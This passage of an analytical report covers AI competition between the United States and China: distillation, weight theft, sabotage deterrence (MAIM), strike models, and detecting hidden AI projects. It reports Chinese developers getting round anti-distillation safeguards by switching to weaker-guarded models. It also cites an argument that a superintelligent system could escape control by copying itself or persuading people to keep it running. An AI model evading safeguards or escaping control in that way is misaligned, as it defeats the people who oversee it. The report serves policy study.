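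In a joint test by CAISI and UK AISI, Kimi K3 scored 32% on a benchmark about exploiting browser flaws, while the leading American models averaged 76%. This gap is indirect evidence of the limits of copying. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that K3's developer, Moonshot, which the White House accuses of copying Claude, may have learned little about hacking because Anthropic blocks advanced requests on the subject. On that reading, K3's strengths are limited to areas where Moonshot could copy Claude.

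The inference is shaky because Chinese models also do worse on other long, difficult tasks, so K3's result doesn't need a special explanation. Anthropic also claims that a distilled model can help someone gain dangerous cyber capabilities even when the copied exchanges contain little about hacking. If that is true, blocking those requests should not have held K3 back so much.

### Stolen weights and research secrets

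A rival that steals a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, gets the whole model without having to train it. The rival needs only enough chips to run the model and engineers who can get it working on them. A trillion weights at one byte each take up a terabyte, so the result of months of training on 100,000 chips fits on an ordinary hard disk.

The stolen copy would gradually fall behind as the leader trained new models. To keep up, the rival would have to steal again or have a research programme able to build on what it took.

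Stealing the leader's unpublished methods helps a rival less, because the rival still has to find the data and chips for its own run. Similarly, Soviet spies could bring home bomb designs but not the factories to make plutonium. Still, if efficiency triples each year, which is the assumption in the section on chips, stealing a year's worth of methods would cut the chips needed for a run to a third.

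Theft could be much harder for outsiders to notice than distillation. The leader might find traces of an intruder or catch an employee passing on documents, but a thief that used the model only in-house would give outsiders nothing to test. If the thief offered the model to the public, answers to unusual questions that nearly matched the original model's could reveal the theft. Theft of methods is even harder to prove, since two teams that read the same papers can easily have the same idea.

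The American accusations described above concern copied outputs, not stolen weights, but officials also worry about theft. In written testimony to a House committee in April 2026, Mahmood listed economic theft and espionage alongside distillation as ways Chinese companies and state-backed operatives take American AI. President Trump's memorandum on military AI, described in The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster*, directs officials to work with willing companies to protect frontier models from theft or replication.

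### Published methods and open-weight models

A published paper gives a rival an idea and some evidence that it works, which can save months of failed experiments. The rival still has to supply the chips, the data and the many details that papers leave out. Developers often name the published methods they used in their technical reports, so this kind of copying is usually easy to trace, at least for released models.

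If a model's weights are open, a rival can legally get everything it would get by stealing them, but it still needs hardware to run the model. McGuire notes that Kimi K3 is too large for an ordinary laptop or desktop and needs advanced chips, almost all of which American companies make. If the rival adapts the model and publishes the adapted weights, anyone can compare them with the originals.

The leading American developers now give away little in this way, because they keep their best models closed. The agencies' advisory does list one small open-weight OpenAI model, gpt-oss-20b, among the models Moonshot used. In the other direction, Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) cites a report that the American company Thinking Machines used Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5, among other models, to generate early training data.

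### The leader's security and its release date

A leader can slow a rival's response by protecting its models better. For example, Anthropic now shows users a summary of Claude's reasoning, which makes the transcripts less useful for training. It also blocks requests that it confidently links to distillation.

These measures may already be working. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), a Reuters report with unnamed sources, says that safeguards against distillation helped delay Z.ai's next model and slowed Moonshot. The sources also blame American chip restrictions, so the two effects are hard to separate. Chan expects stronger safeguards to slow minor updates first, and a loss of computing power to hinder the large pretraining runs behind flagship models. Z.ai's delayed model, GLM-5.5, is a flagship, which suggests that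 chip restrictions may be the bigger cause of its delay.

One company's security may achieve little if its competitors are careless. Anthropic says Z.ai tried to copy hacking skills from Claude Fable, its best publicly available model, and gave up when the safeguards spoiled the results. Z.ai's staff then turned to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and to another American developer's best model, because they thought those models had weaker safeguards. How quickly a rival can respond may therefore depend on the least protected model from any company that is nearly as good as the leader's. Chinese developers can also buy records of other people's conversations with American models, which no single company can easily prevent.

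The leader's other choice is whether to release the model. Copying can begin almost immediately after a public release. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. By contrast, Anthropic had seen no attempts to distil Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which it hadn't opened to the general public. Anthropic can only report the attempts it detects, but the difference is what one would expect if public access makes copying much easier.

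A leader that trains in secret can keep its lead for longer, though only up to a point. If the rival also starts developing the same ability independently when the leader finishes its model, the lead lasts for

$$\text{lead} = \min(\text{delay before release} + \text{copying time},\ \text{independent development time})$$

Suppose copying would take the rival two months and independent development ten. Releasing the model immediately gives the leader a two-month lead, and releasing it after six months gives an eight-month lead. Holding it back for more than eight months gains nothing, because the rival will catch up independently by month ten. Hiding the model's existence could extend the lead further.

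The leader gives up sales while it keeps the model in-house, and it still has to guard against theft. If a rival stole the weights after three months and needed two weeks to get the model running, the lead would end after about three and a half months, even if the leader had planned to wait a year.

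## Could a rival deter the move or undo it?

A rival that can't match a new model by training or copying may still be able to stop the leader from building it. The best-known version of this idea is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a proposal for deterrence by sabotage that Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang published in March 2025. Six months later, *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) replied to the proposal's critics.

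AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* notes that the main threat in MAIM is preventive sabotage, in which the rival acts before the leader has finished the system. Hendrycks and Khoja compare this to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. The name recalls mutual assured destruction, but that relies on retaliation, which deters each nuclear power from attacking because the other could still destroy it in return.

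They think that if only one state had superhuman AI scientists, it could quickly develop weapons that nobody else could counter, and might even make other states' nuclear weapons useless. Russia would not trust an American promise to use such a system only for peaceful purposes, so it would have a strong reason to disrupt the project first. The danger is greatest during what they call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems do the research on their successors without human help. A lead of a few months could then grow until no rival could close it.

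States may have good reasons to want sabotage but be unable to carry it out, or others may not believe that they would. *Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, lists seven conditions for successful deterrence. Two of them are that the rival's capability is credible and that its will is credible. Another is that the threatened harm must exceed what the leader could gain. A rival with excellent hackers might have the capability but still fail to deter the leader, because the leader doubts that the rival would dare to attack or expects to recover quickly.

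Hendrycks and Khoja argue that sabotage is feasible because frontier data centres cost billions of dollars and are too large and hot to put underground easily. They also describe security at most AI companies as remarkably lax, and chip supply as so fragile that a powerful state could block it for months or years. Fixing these weaknesses would take time and money that a developer would rather spend on its models. These are good reasons to expect sabotage could do some damage, but they don't show how long a project would take to recover.

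### Would anyone believe the threat?

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr restates the objections that he and his RAND colleagues Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller made in 2025. They argued that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. If so, threatening a large attack means threatening nuclear war over a training run, and that threat is hard to believe.

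Hendrycks and Khoja don't directly answer the point about the number of targets. They recommend increasingly severe steps, so that a rival could begin with a mild one and show that it was willing to go further. A threat to take a mild step is more believable, but the step would do less damage.

Even a cyberattack could be too risky for a rival. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, note that America's 2018 Nuclear Posture Review allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. They think China's leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war. Hendrycks and Khoja cite much the same policy as evidence that vague threats can work, since no rival seems eager to find out how large an attack on critical infrastructure would bring a nuclear response. But if a vague threat protects the American power grid, it may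 also protect American data centres.

Vagueness matters because a rival has to decide when to act. A missile launch is unmistakable, whereas developers may approach superintelligence through many small steps, none of which obviously justifies an attack. The RAND researchers added that intelligence about a rival's progress would rarely be reliable enough to start a war over. Hendrycks and Khoja propose intelligence recursion as the line that no state may cross. They expect a recursion to take months or years to produce superintelligence, leaving time to respond. If it took only days or weeks, as one critic fears, they would want an earlier line, backed by inspections and other checks.

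Wildeford and Delaney also list seven features that make nuclear deterrence work and argue that MAIM lacks most of them. For example, a nuclear power can usually tell who attacked it and be confident that its retaliation will succeed. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM shouldn't be held to the standards of retaliation because it doesn't need retaliation; anonymous sabotage can still disable a project. Their answer is good where the aim is to reverse a run, but weaker for deterrence, because secret cyber capabilities are hard to demonstrate beforehand without giving them away.

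Governments may not think in these terms. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, an article setting out the proposal, predicts that MAIM will become the default as nations recognize the possibility of AI supremacy. But Mazarr reports that, according to most accounts, Chinese experts see a gradual competition in which widespread use of AI matters as much as having the best model. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that spies and cyber forces routinely prepare for attacks on a rival's technology. Some capability for sabotage therefore probably exists, but political leaders would still have to decide to use it.

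Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, find it hard to imagine a state going to war with a nuclear power over an activity that looks harmless. But they say states might take the risk to avoid a decisive disadvantage, as the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis. They think this would be most likely if the other side's AI were visibly improving itself very quickly. A threat that seems empty today could therefore become credible late in a project.

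### Would sabotage make matters worse?

The RAND researchers' most serious worry was that MAIM would make war more likely. Each side would watch the other with near-paranoia, never sure whether the critical moment had come, and could easily attack by mistake. Hendrycks and Khoja attribute this danger to the race for superintelligence itself, and think that agreed steps, regular talks and verification would reduce it. They are probably right that a frightened state might attack even without an announced doctrine, but a public doctrine of sabotage would give each side another reason to expect an attack.

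Mazarr suggests that the United States and China instead promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, while protecting and dispersing their own infrastructure so that an attack would achieve little. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also proposes deterring conflict by making the American AI industry more resilient. Hendrycks and Khoja would avoid some kinds of protection because a rival could see those measures as preparation for a bid for dominance.

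The disagreement comes partly from different expectations about how superintelligence will arrive. Mazarr expects many small advances, spread unevenly across fields, with no moment at which one state could dominate the rest. In that case, better protection for data centres should calm everyone. If a recursion could produce a sudden advantage, a rival might instead attack before the leader had finished protecting its data centres.

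### Does the threat outweigh the gain?

The RAND researchers, as quoted by Hendrycks and Khoja, also made an objection unrelated to fear of war: a state loses about as much by halting its project as by having it sabotaged, since it loses the programme either way. The leading state might as well continue and hope that the sabotage fails.

A small calculation shows when this objection holds. Suppose the finished project is worth *V* to the leader, the rival's sabotage would succeed with probability *q*, and successful sabotage would cost the leader the project and do further damage *D*. If the leader backs down, it can still do something the rival tolerates, such as developing AI more slowly, which is worth *S*. The leader does better to back down if

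$$q > \frac{V-S}{V+D}$$

If the tolerated alternative is worth nothing (*S* = 0) and sabotage does no further damage (*D* = 0), even a 90% chance of successful sabotage won't deter the move. If *V* is 100 and the alternative is worth 40, the threat deters the move once that chance exceeds 60%. If sabotage also did further damage worth 50, any chance above 40% would be enough.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer the objection in a similar way. They would direct threats at especially dangerous methods, such as recursion, and leave the leader free to use safer ones. They also argue that a leader determined to continue would have to spend heavily on protection, which would slow it down. A rival's ability to deter therefore depends on what it demands as well as on what it can destroy, because ending a programme takes a much stronger threat than changing how it is run.

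### How long would an attack delay the leader?

The calculation assumes that successful sabotage ends the project. In a quantitative model published in 2026, however, physical attacks on computing infrastructure only delayed a determined state.

The strike model starts with the effective compute needed for a given level of AI, such as superintelligence. Effective compute counts better algorithms as well as more chips, so a method that halves the operations needed for a result doubles the effective compute. The model forecasts when the United States and China would reach the target, then removes part of their computing power and calculates how much later they would get there. It takes ChinaTalk's estimate that China has about 14% of world compute and lowers it to 9% at the time of the attack, because stricter controls might have cut imports, smuggling and rentals by then.

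| Scenario | Effect on progress |
|---|---|
| One-time loss of 50–90% of existing compute | Very little delay |
| Loss of new chip supply | Peak delay nearly ten times as long, but much less if the attack comes late |
| Both losses together | Similar peak, but later attacks remain effective for longer |
| Both losses, plus continuing loss of 90% of new compute | Much longer delay |

The model's rough overall estimate is a delay of one to five years. Attacks in the last year before superintelligence caused delays of at most three years in every scenario.

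A one-time loss matters so little because computing power grows very fast in the model. Suppose a country has 100 units of compute and its stock doubles every year. An attack destroys 90 units, but the country keeps building on its original schedule. It then reaches 200 units about six months late and 400 units only three and a half months late. Cutting off the supply of new chips does more to delay a project planned for the distant future, because most of the chips it needs don't exist yet.

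The country can also give its surviving chips to one developer. The model assumes that after an attack the government would give the leading company 90% of the remaining compute, all for research. Suppose that company held 20% of the national total before the attack and, as the model also assumes, used 37% of its share to serve customers. That left it 12.6% of the national total for research. If an attack destroyed 90% of the country's compute, pooling would give the company 9% of the original total, nearly three quarters of its earlier research compute. If the attack destroyed only 80%, the company would have 18%, more than it had for research before the attack.

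In the strike model, pooling everyone else's chips in the leading company almost makes up for the combined loss of existing compute and chip supply. An attack on supply alone could even speed that company up by prompting the government to pool the chips. Pooling would probably help less in practice, because scattered chips are poorly suited to large training runs.

Better algorithms reduce the delay further. At the threefold yearly gain assumed in the section on chips, a country that lost two thirds of its compute could repeat its previous best run a year later without any new chips. But researchers need chips to test new methods, so losing compute also slows algorithmic progress, an effect the strike model includes.

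It also assumes that AI does more and more of the research, so software progress speeds up even when chips are scarce. The conclusion that no state could hold back superintelligence indefinitely depends heavily on this assumption, as does the three-year limit on late attacks. If people still do most of the research, or if AI research runs short of chips for experiments, the delays could be much longer, especially if the losses continued. The effects of replacement and pooling depend much less on fast software progress, but they do depend on the country being willing and able to keep building.

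That willingness is doubtful, because investors and insurers might refuse to pay for new data centres after an attack, and the government might not replace their money. The model also covers only computing infrastructure, so it provides no estimate for cyberattacks, sanctions or the loss of key staff.

If an attack would only delay a project, threatening it deters less. In the earlier example, the project was worth 100 to the leader and the alternative 40. If a delay reduces the project's value by only half, the threat of delay alone can't deter the leader, because even certain sabotage would leave it with 50, more than the alternative is worth. If successful sabotage also did further damage of 50, its chance of success would have to exceed 60% to deter the leader, compared with 40% if it destroyed the project's entire value. The leader loses more from a delay if the rival can use the time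 to overtake it.

The rival would also find it hard to make good use of the time gained by an attack. The attack would convince the leader that the rival was dangerous, and might push the leader's AI work into protected military facilities with less outside scrutiny. A rival that attacked to gain time for safety research could easily make the leader's project more hurried and secretive.

### What would an assessor look for?

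An assessor would first ask how concentrated the leader's computing power is and how fast the leader could replace it. Both countries put a growing share of their chips in very large data centres, which favours an attacker. In the strike model, an attacker would still have to hit several dozen targets, by a conservative estimate, to cause a delay of several years. A single site may contain several targets, which may partly explain why the RAND researchers counted hundreds. Construction times, chip orders and unused buildings would help show how fast the leader could recover.

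Here the United States has a large advantage. Epoch puts the American share of world compute at 72% and the Chinese share at 10%, so an attack would have to destroy 86% of American capacity just to reduce it to China's level. The United States could then rebuild with Nvidia's output, which is many times Huawei's. China has much less compute to lose but would find it harder to replace, because it depends heavily on imported, smuggled and rented chips.

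An assessment must compare the rival's military and cyber reach with the defences it would face. China's armed forces are far less able than America's to operate across an ocean, and the strike model's author considers a Chinese first strike on American AI infrastructure almost infeasible. A cyberattack avoids the problem of distance, but it usually reveals the weakness it exploited, which the defender can then fix. Useful evidence includes past intrusions, how long they went unnoticed and how quickly the victims recovered. Hackers' success in stealing a company's documents is weak evidence that they could keep its data centres out of action.

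Each country can interfere with the other without an attack by restricting supplies. The United States can restrict the chips that China buys, and it has begun to restrict those that Chinese companies rent abroad. China dominates the processing of rare earths, a group of metals with many industrial uses, and of other critical materials. It could withhold them from American manufacturers, but according to the paper that presents the strike model, the United States could replace these materials more easily than China could replace advanced chips.

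To estimate how much time such a restriction would gain, an assessor would need to know how large the stockpiles are, how quickly other producers could expand and whether manufacturers could use less. The harm to the country imposing the restriction also matters. Rendall and colleagues note that a large share of the world's advanced chips comes from Taiwan. If China disrupted that supply, it would slow American developers but also leave fewer chips to smuggle into China. Economic pressure takes time to work, so it is better suited to slowing a series of projects than to stopping a run that already has its chips.

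Evidence about a rival's willingness to bear retaliation is the hardest to find. Public warnings take little effort, so an assessor would give more weight to preparations that take substantial effort, such as contingency plans that leaders have reviewed or stockpiles that would help the country withstand sanctions. China has an additional reason to hold back, because its computing base is smaller and harder to replace than America's, and an American counterattack on it could leave China further behind than before. But a Chinese government that already expected to lose everything might care less about that, so willingness also depends on the size of the expected gap, as in the earlier example of the 60-month rival.

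### Nuclear weapons as a response

The United States and China both have nuclear weapons. If either country started a dangerous training run, its nuclear forces would discourage the other from bombing the data centre. This reduces a rival's ability to reverse a run by force, even if its missiles could reach the site.

Nuclear threats may do more to limit what a leader can do with a finished system than to stop the training run. China would have trouble convincing anyone that it would start a nuclear war over a training run. It could far more credibly threaten nuclear retaliation if the United States used superintelligence to attack it or overthrow its government. Even if China could not match, deter or sabotage the run, it could still deter the most dangerous uses of the resulting system.

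The threat of nuclear retaliation works only if enough of the weapons would survive. Rendall and colleagues describe fears that advanced AI could find submarines and mobile missile launchers, or create an impenetrable missile defence. Wildeford and Delaney think a rival could probably protect its nuclear systems well enough to keep a credible ability to retaliate. Rendall and colleagues report that Fearon, in an essay for Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), argued that a superintelligent system would struggle to overcome the available countermeasures.

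Nobody can test this because the systems in question don't exist, but an assessor can examine how many weapons would have to survive an attack to make it unacceptable, how varied the arsenal is, and how quickly weapons could be moved or replaced. A state with many kinds of launcher has less to fear from a breakthrough against one of them. Rendall and colleagues warn that unjustified fears of a disarming strike could still make states quicker to use their weapons in a crisis.

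For a nuclear power with little AI of its own, these weapons may be almost the only way to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that Russia might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models. An American assessment would miss this danger if it considered only China, the country with the second-best models.

### Undoing a run and undoing a deployment

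A rival has the best chance of reversing the move while training is still under way. The unfinished model may exist in only a few places, and it has not yet changed anything outside the company. But developers regularly save copies of a model during training. If sabotage interrupts a 100-day run on day 60 and destroys every saved copy, the developer loses 60 days of work. If a copy from day 59 survives, the developer loses one day of work plus the time needed to repair the data centre or find other chips.

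Once training is finished, the developer can store the weights in many places, so destroying the data centre that produced them no longer destroys the model. Losing the data centre still limits how many copies the developer can run, which would hinder automated research more than it would hinder a cyberattack.

Whether a rival can undo a deployment also depends on whether the leader releases the weights. A company that keeps the weights and sells access can withdraw the model if a threat or an agreement persuades it to. Once it releases the weights, it can't recall the copies that others have downloaded, and sabotaging the company would do almost nothing to those users.

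The move could be even harder to undo if the system escaped human control. Rendall and colleagues argue that a superintelligent system could spread copies of itself over the internet, as computer viruses do, or persuade people to leave it running. They conclude that the only chance to stop it would be before it became superintelligent. Unlike most viruses, the largest current models need advanced chips that ordinary computers don't have. Future systems might run on less advanced hardware, or might find enough suitable computers anyway.

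Some effects would survive even if every copy of the system disappeared. Researchers would remember the methods, and other people would keep the software, discoveries or weapon designs the system had produced. If the leader had already used the system to design and build a better missile defence, the rival would have to find a way past that defence, because destroying the computers would no longer help.

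## Can a rival hide its strength or exaggerate it?

A leader that fears sabotage has a reason to keep its project secret, and it may even want to look weaker than it is. An August 2025 article in AI Frontiers suggested that China, for example, might spread false information to make its programme look less advanced to Washington than it was.

A rival that would take a long time to match the leader may instead want to exaggerate its strength. In the earlier worked example, the leader moved only against a rival with a response time of 24 months. That rival would be safer if it seemed to need only six, because the leader would then expect to gain too little from moving. The Soviet Union bluffed in this way about its bombers and missiles. Companies also exaggerate for more ordinary reasons, such as attracting investors, and may publish only their best benchmark results.

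A company can hide one source of computing power while exaggerating another. A Chinese developer that trained a model on smuggled Nvidia chips would have reason to conceal them and say it used Huawei's. An analyst who believed this claim would underestimate the developer's hardware and overestimate Huawei's chips.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* documents a probable exaggeration in the United Arab Emirates. In April 2025 the data centre company Khazna announced that the steel structures of its new site in Ajman were complete. A satellite image from earlier that month shows unfinished foundations, and the steel was only nearing completion around August. Khazna may have meant something different by "steel structures". But it had promised to open the site by the third quarter of 2025, and later moved completion of the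 first phase to December 2026.

Secrecy can also attract spies. *Andrew Lohn Testimony* (2026) pointed out that outsiders couldn't try Anthropic's Mythos, so China would have to steal the model to learn what it could do.

### Is AI progress too hard to observe?

MAIM works only if each side notices when the other is getting close to superintelligence. Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers that both sides could easily get this wrong. The United States might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, mistake this for a bid for dominance and sabotage the project. Or it might not notice a real bid until it was too late.

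The usual reply is that large training runs are hard to hide. War on the Rocks, for example, describes data centres and their power sources as visible physical infrastructure. This reply answers some of Arnold's objections better than others.

Arnold's main objection is that chips and data centres are poor measures of progress, because better algorithms, architectures and data can matter as much, and satellite images don't show better algorithms. His example is DeepSeek's R1, which needed much less infrastructure than leading American models and surprised senior American officials in January 2025. But Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, notes that many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers at the frontier still need large clusters to test them. An analyst who knows a rival's hardware can therefore estimate a rough limit on what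 the rival can do, but would set that limit three times too low after missing a threefold gain in efficiency.

He also worries that a breakthrough could come too quickly for anyone to react. Visible construction gives early warning of new capacity, but it doesn't show when a rival starts a dangerous run in a finished building. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of a proposed agreement between the United States and China, adds in the discussion below it that radar can detect a missile launch, but there is no equally clear signal that AI has begun to improve dangerously fast. Governments might have to rely on a panel of experts who often disagree to conclude that it probably had.

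Another difficulty is that AI development takes place at many companies and sites. If each site is visible, this mostly means more work for analysts. The problem is more serious if a developer splits one run among many small clusters. This practice is growing, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) considers it a challenge for detection. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* argues that an evader would be highly unlikely to keep such an operation secret, but it assumes an international agreement in force that would give inspectors powers they don't have now. MIRI also advocates such an agreement, so it has an interest in showing that one could work.

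Arnold's remaining objection is that spying can itself cause a crisis, partly because an agent who learns how far a rival has got can also steal its methods. Satellites largely avoid this problem. As Scher notes, arms-control treaties from SALT I to New START explicitly allowed each side to monitor the other by its own technical means, and forbade interference with that monitoring. But a state that wants to know about an unreleased model or a secret algorithm probably still needs a spy or an informant.

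Arnold thinks China has the easier task, because security at American companies is lax and Chinese companies are harder to infiltrate. The United States can at least examine the many models that Chinese developers release openly. American estimates may therefore depend more on released models, and Chinese estimates more on stolen information.

### What can outsiders detect?

Large data centres are much easier to find than small ones. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes how the outward signs of a data centre are fainter at smaller sizes.

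| Size in H100-equivalents | Approximate power | What is visible from outside |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large chillers, which are unusual on such a small building |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Air-cooled chillers like those on a hospital or supermarket |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | A 12-metre container with ordinary cooling units |

Koopmanschap and Barten cite a program that searched satellite images for data centres. It recognised every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that size. They acknowledge that the 10-megawatt limit rests on this one analysis, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

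These figures assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. If a rival does, Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out secret sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. A site with 100,000 would need about 145 days for a run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations, but four years for the run ten times larger. A single hidden site of this size is therefore a poor way to match the largest runs, though it could run a stolen model or test new methods.

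*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds that a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents could operate under the sea, perhaps undetected, but that large training runs need a lot of hands-on maintenance, which is very difficult underwater. Monitoring shipyards and cable-laying vessels by satellite would improve the chance of detecting construction or repair work. A data center in a disused mine would be much easier to maintain, and its owner could pass off the construction as mining.

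Electricity use is another clue, since data centres draw power steadily day and night. But cryptocurrency mines and some factories do too, and a rival's utilities would be unlikely to share their records. A hidden site might also have its own power source instead of using the grid. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) estimates that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts, and notes that the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce at least that much.

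Satellite images are better for following a known site than for finding a new one. According to the Federation of American Scientists, Epoch used cooling equipment to estimate that xAI's Colossus site in Memphis drew between 200 and 500 megawatts, compared with a published capacity of 300. Images can also reveal what official documents leave out. The permits offered to xAI covered 15 gas turbines, but an aerial photograph from spring 2025 showed 35. Ordinary images can't show what is happening indoors. A heat-sensing satellite launched in March 2026 might help to distinguish a working data centre from an empty shell, but probably not a training run from a chatbot service.

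Sales records help show who owns the chips. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to particular companies and another 1.1 million to China as a whole. They expect investigators could trace much of the remainder, leaving perhaps a million chips unaccounted for, which puts a rough upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster. But Epoch's catalogue of large data centres covers only 15% of the total, so analysts often know who bought a chip without knowing where it is. Baker and colleagues suggest also checking the suppliers of other specialised equipment.

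The AI Futures Project, which writes detailed scenarios about advanced AI, has estimated how much computing power China could divert to a secret project if it spent a year preparing before an agreement took effect and wanted to avoid leaving unambiguous evidence. Its 80% range, quoted in a comment on *additional research for plan a*, is 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's AI compute. That would be 20,000 to 280,000 H100-equivalents out of today's total of about 20 million. The upper figure would be enough to finish the smaller run in under two months and the larger one in about 17 months. The group is very unsure of its modelling, and the estimate assumes competent American monitoring under the agreement. China could presumably hide more without an agreement.

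People may give away a secret that satellites miss. Scher thinks perhaps tens of thousands of researchers matter to frontier AI, few enough for an intelligence agency to notice when a group of them changes employer or stops publishing. Financial records might also reveal the hiring or chip rentals. As AI systems do more of the research, though, there will be fewer people to watch and fewer who could leak the secret.

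*Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* considers whether a company could secretly use AI to make very rapid progress, and notes that leaks become more likely as more people know. If each of 20 employees independently had a 1% chance of leaking, the chance of at least one leak would be 18%. With 200 employees it would be 87%. Scher proposes that governments offer whistleblowers money, or asylum for themselves and their families, which could make leaks more likely.

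None of these methods reliably detects a new algorithm. According to a study Scher cites, developers needed fewer than eight H100-equivalents for about half of the innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. He knows of no way to find every cluster that small. An informant might reveal a new algorithm, but might not realise how important it was.

Models kept for internal use are also hard to assess. A security specialist told The Cipher Brief in 2026 that China has models it hasn't made public, so the real gap could be smaller or larger than public comparisons suggest. He gave no example. A company may eventually have to release its model anyway if it needs customers to help improve the next one.

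### How much should an alarm change the estimate?

Suppose an agency thinks there is a 5% chance that a rival has a secret project. Its monitoring system raises an alarm 80% of the time when there is a project and 10% of the time when there isn't. These numbers are invented. After an alarm, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{project after alarm}) = \frac{0.05 \times 0.80}{0.05 \times 0.80 + 0.95 \times 0.10} \approx 30\%$$

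Of 1,000 similar rivals, 50 would have a project, and 40 of those would set off the alarm. Of the 950 without one, 95 would set it off too, so only 40 of the 135 alarms would be correct. If the agency's government sabotaged a rival after every alarm, about seven in ten attacks would hit one with no secret project. When there is no alarm, the probability of a project falls to about 1%.

A rival can change these results by hiding a project better, or by bluffing when it has none.

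| Case | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Probability after an alarm | Probability after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original figures | 80% | 10% | 30% | 1.2% |
| Better concealment | 40% | 10% | 17% | 3.4% |
| Excellent concealment | 10% | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| Frequent bluffing | 80% | 40% | 10% | 1.7% |

Concealment mostly makes silence less informative, while bluffing mostly does the same to alarms. When the detection rate equals the false-alarm rate, the monitoring system is useless and the agency is left with its original 5% estimate of the risk. If the agency doesn't realise this and still believes that it detects 80% of projects when the rival has cut the rate to 10%, it will take silence to mean a 1% risk when the risk is really 5%.

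A second alarm raises the probability from 30% to 77% if it comes from an independent source with the same error rates, but it adds almost nothing if it comes from the same informant as the first.

Nobody knows these rates well. Epoch's range for the detection of chip smuggling, for example, is 10% to 80%. Even with better sensors, a government would still have to decide how much doubt to accept. War on the Rocks draws this lesson from the nuclear test-ban talks of 1963, in which each side's position on the number of inspections reflected a political judgement about how much doubt was acceptable. The resulting treaty did not cover underground tests, the hardest kind to verify.

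### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons and then greatly expanded its work on them. Much of this work took place at Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that officially made vaccines and other civilian products. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (Leitenberg and Zilinskas, 2012) shows how little Western governments understood about the program until 1989. That October, Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of the institutes, defected to Britain. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy head, reached the United States in 1992 and revealed much more.

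Western agencies had received some warnings. In April 1979 anthrax killed more than 60 people in the city of Sverdlovsk, near a military biological site. American officials suspected an accident at the site, but Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson was among those who at first found the Soviet explanation plausible. In 1994 he and his colleagues published evidence that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow zone downwind of the site.

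Satellites could photograph factories, but a factory that grows bacteria for vaccines can look much like one that grows them for weapons. Data centres pose the same problem because a secret training run and an ordinary cloud service can use identical buildings and chips.

The Soviet case also shows that the simple calculation about leaks can be wrong. Tens of thousands of people worked in the programme, yet about 15 years passed before a senior insider revealed its scale to the West. Many knew only about their own part of the work, and the state could stop most from leaving. An AI project in a closed country might keep its secrets equally well, though its researchers would probably have more contact with foreigners than Soviet weapons scientists did.

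### Iraq's missing weapons

American intelligence agencies made the opposite mistake about Iraq. In October 2002 they jointly concluded that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. After the 2003 invasion, the Iraq Survey Group, an American-led team, searched the country and found no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons. Its 2004 report concluded that Iraq had secretly destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991 and had not restarted its nuclear programme.

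The analysts had some reason to be suspicious. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors had discovered that Iraq's nuclear programme was much more advanced than Western agencies had thought. Iraq had lied repeatedly since then, and it lacked the records to prove that it had destroyed its old weapons.

A presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb reported in 2005 that the agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their judgements about these weapons. It found that analysts started by assuming Iraq was hiding weapons and tended to dismiss contrary evidence as Iraqi deception. The Bayesian example shows the effect on an estimate. If analysts begin 90% sure that there is a programme and expect to detect 80% of programmes, finding nothing should lower the probability to 67%. If they assume that the target hides so well that they would detect only 20%, the probability falls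 only to 89%.

The commission also found that the judgement about biological weapons depended heavily on one Iraqi defector, code-named Curveball, who had invented his account of mobile laboratories. American analysts received his claims through German intelligence in many separate reports. Defectors had exposed Biopreparat, but analysts can rely on a defector's claims only as far as they can check them.

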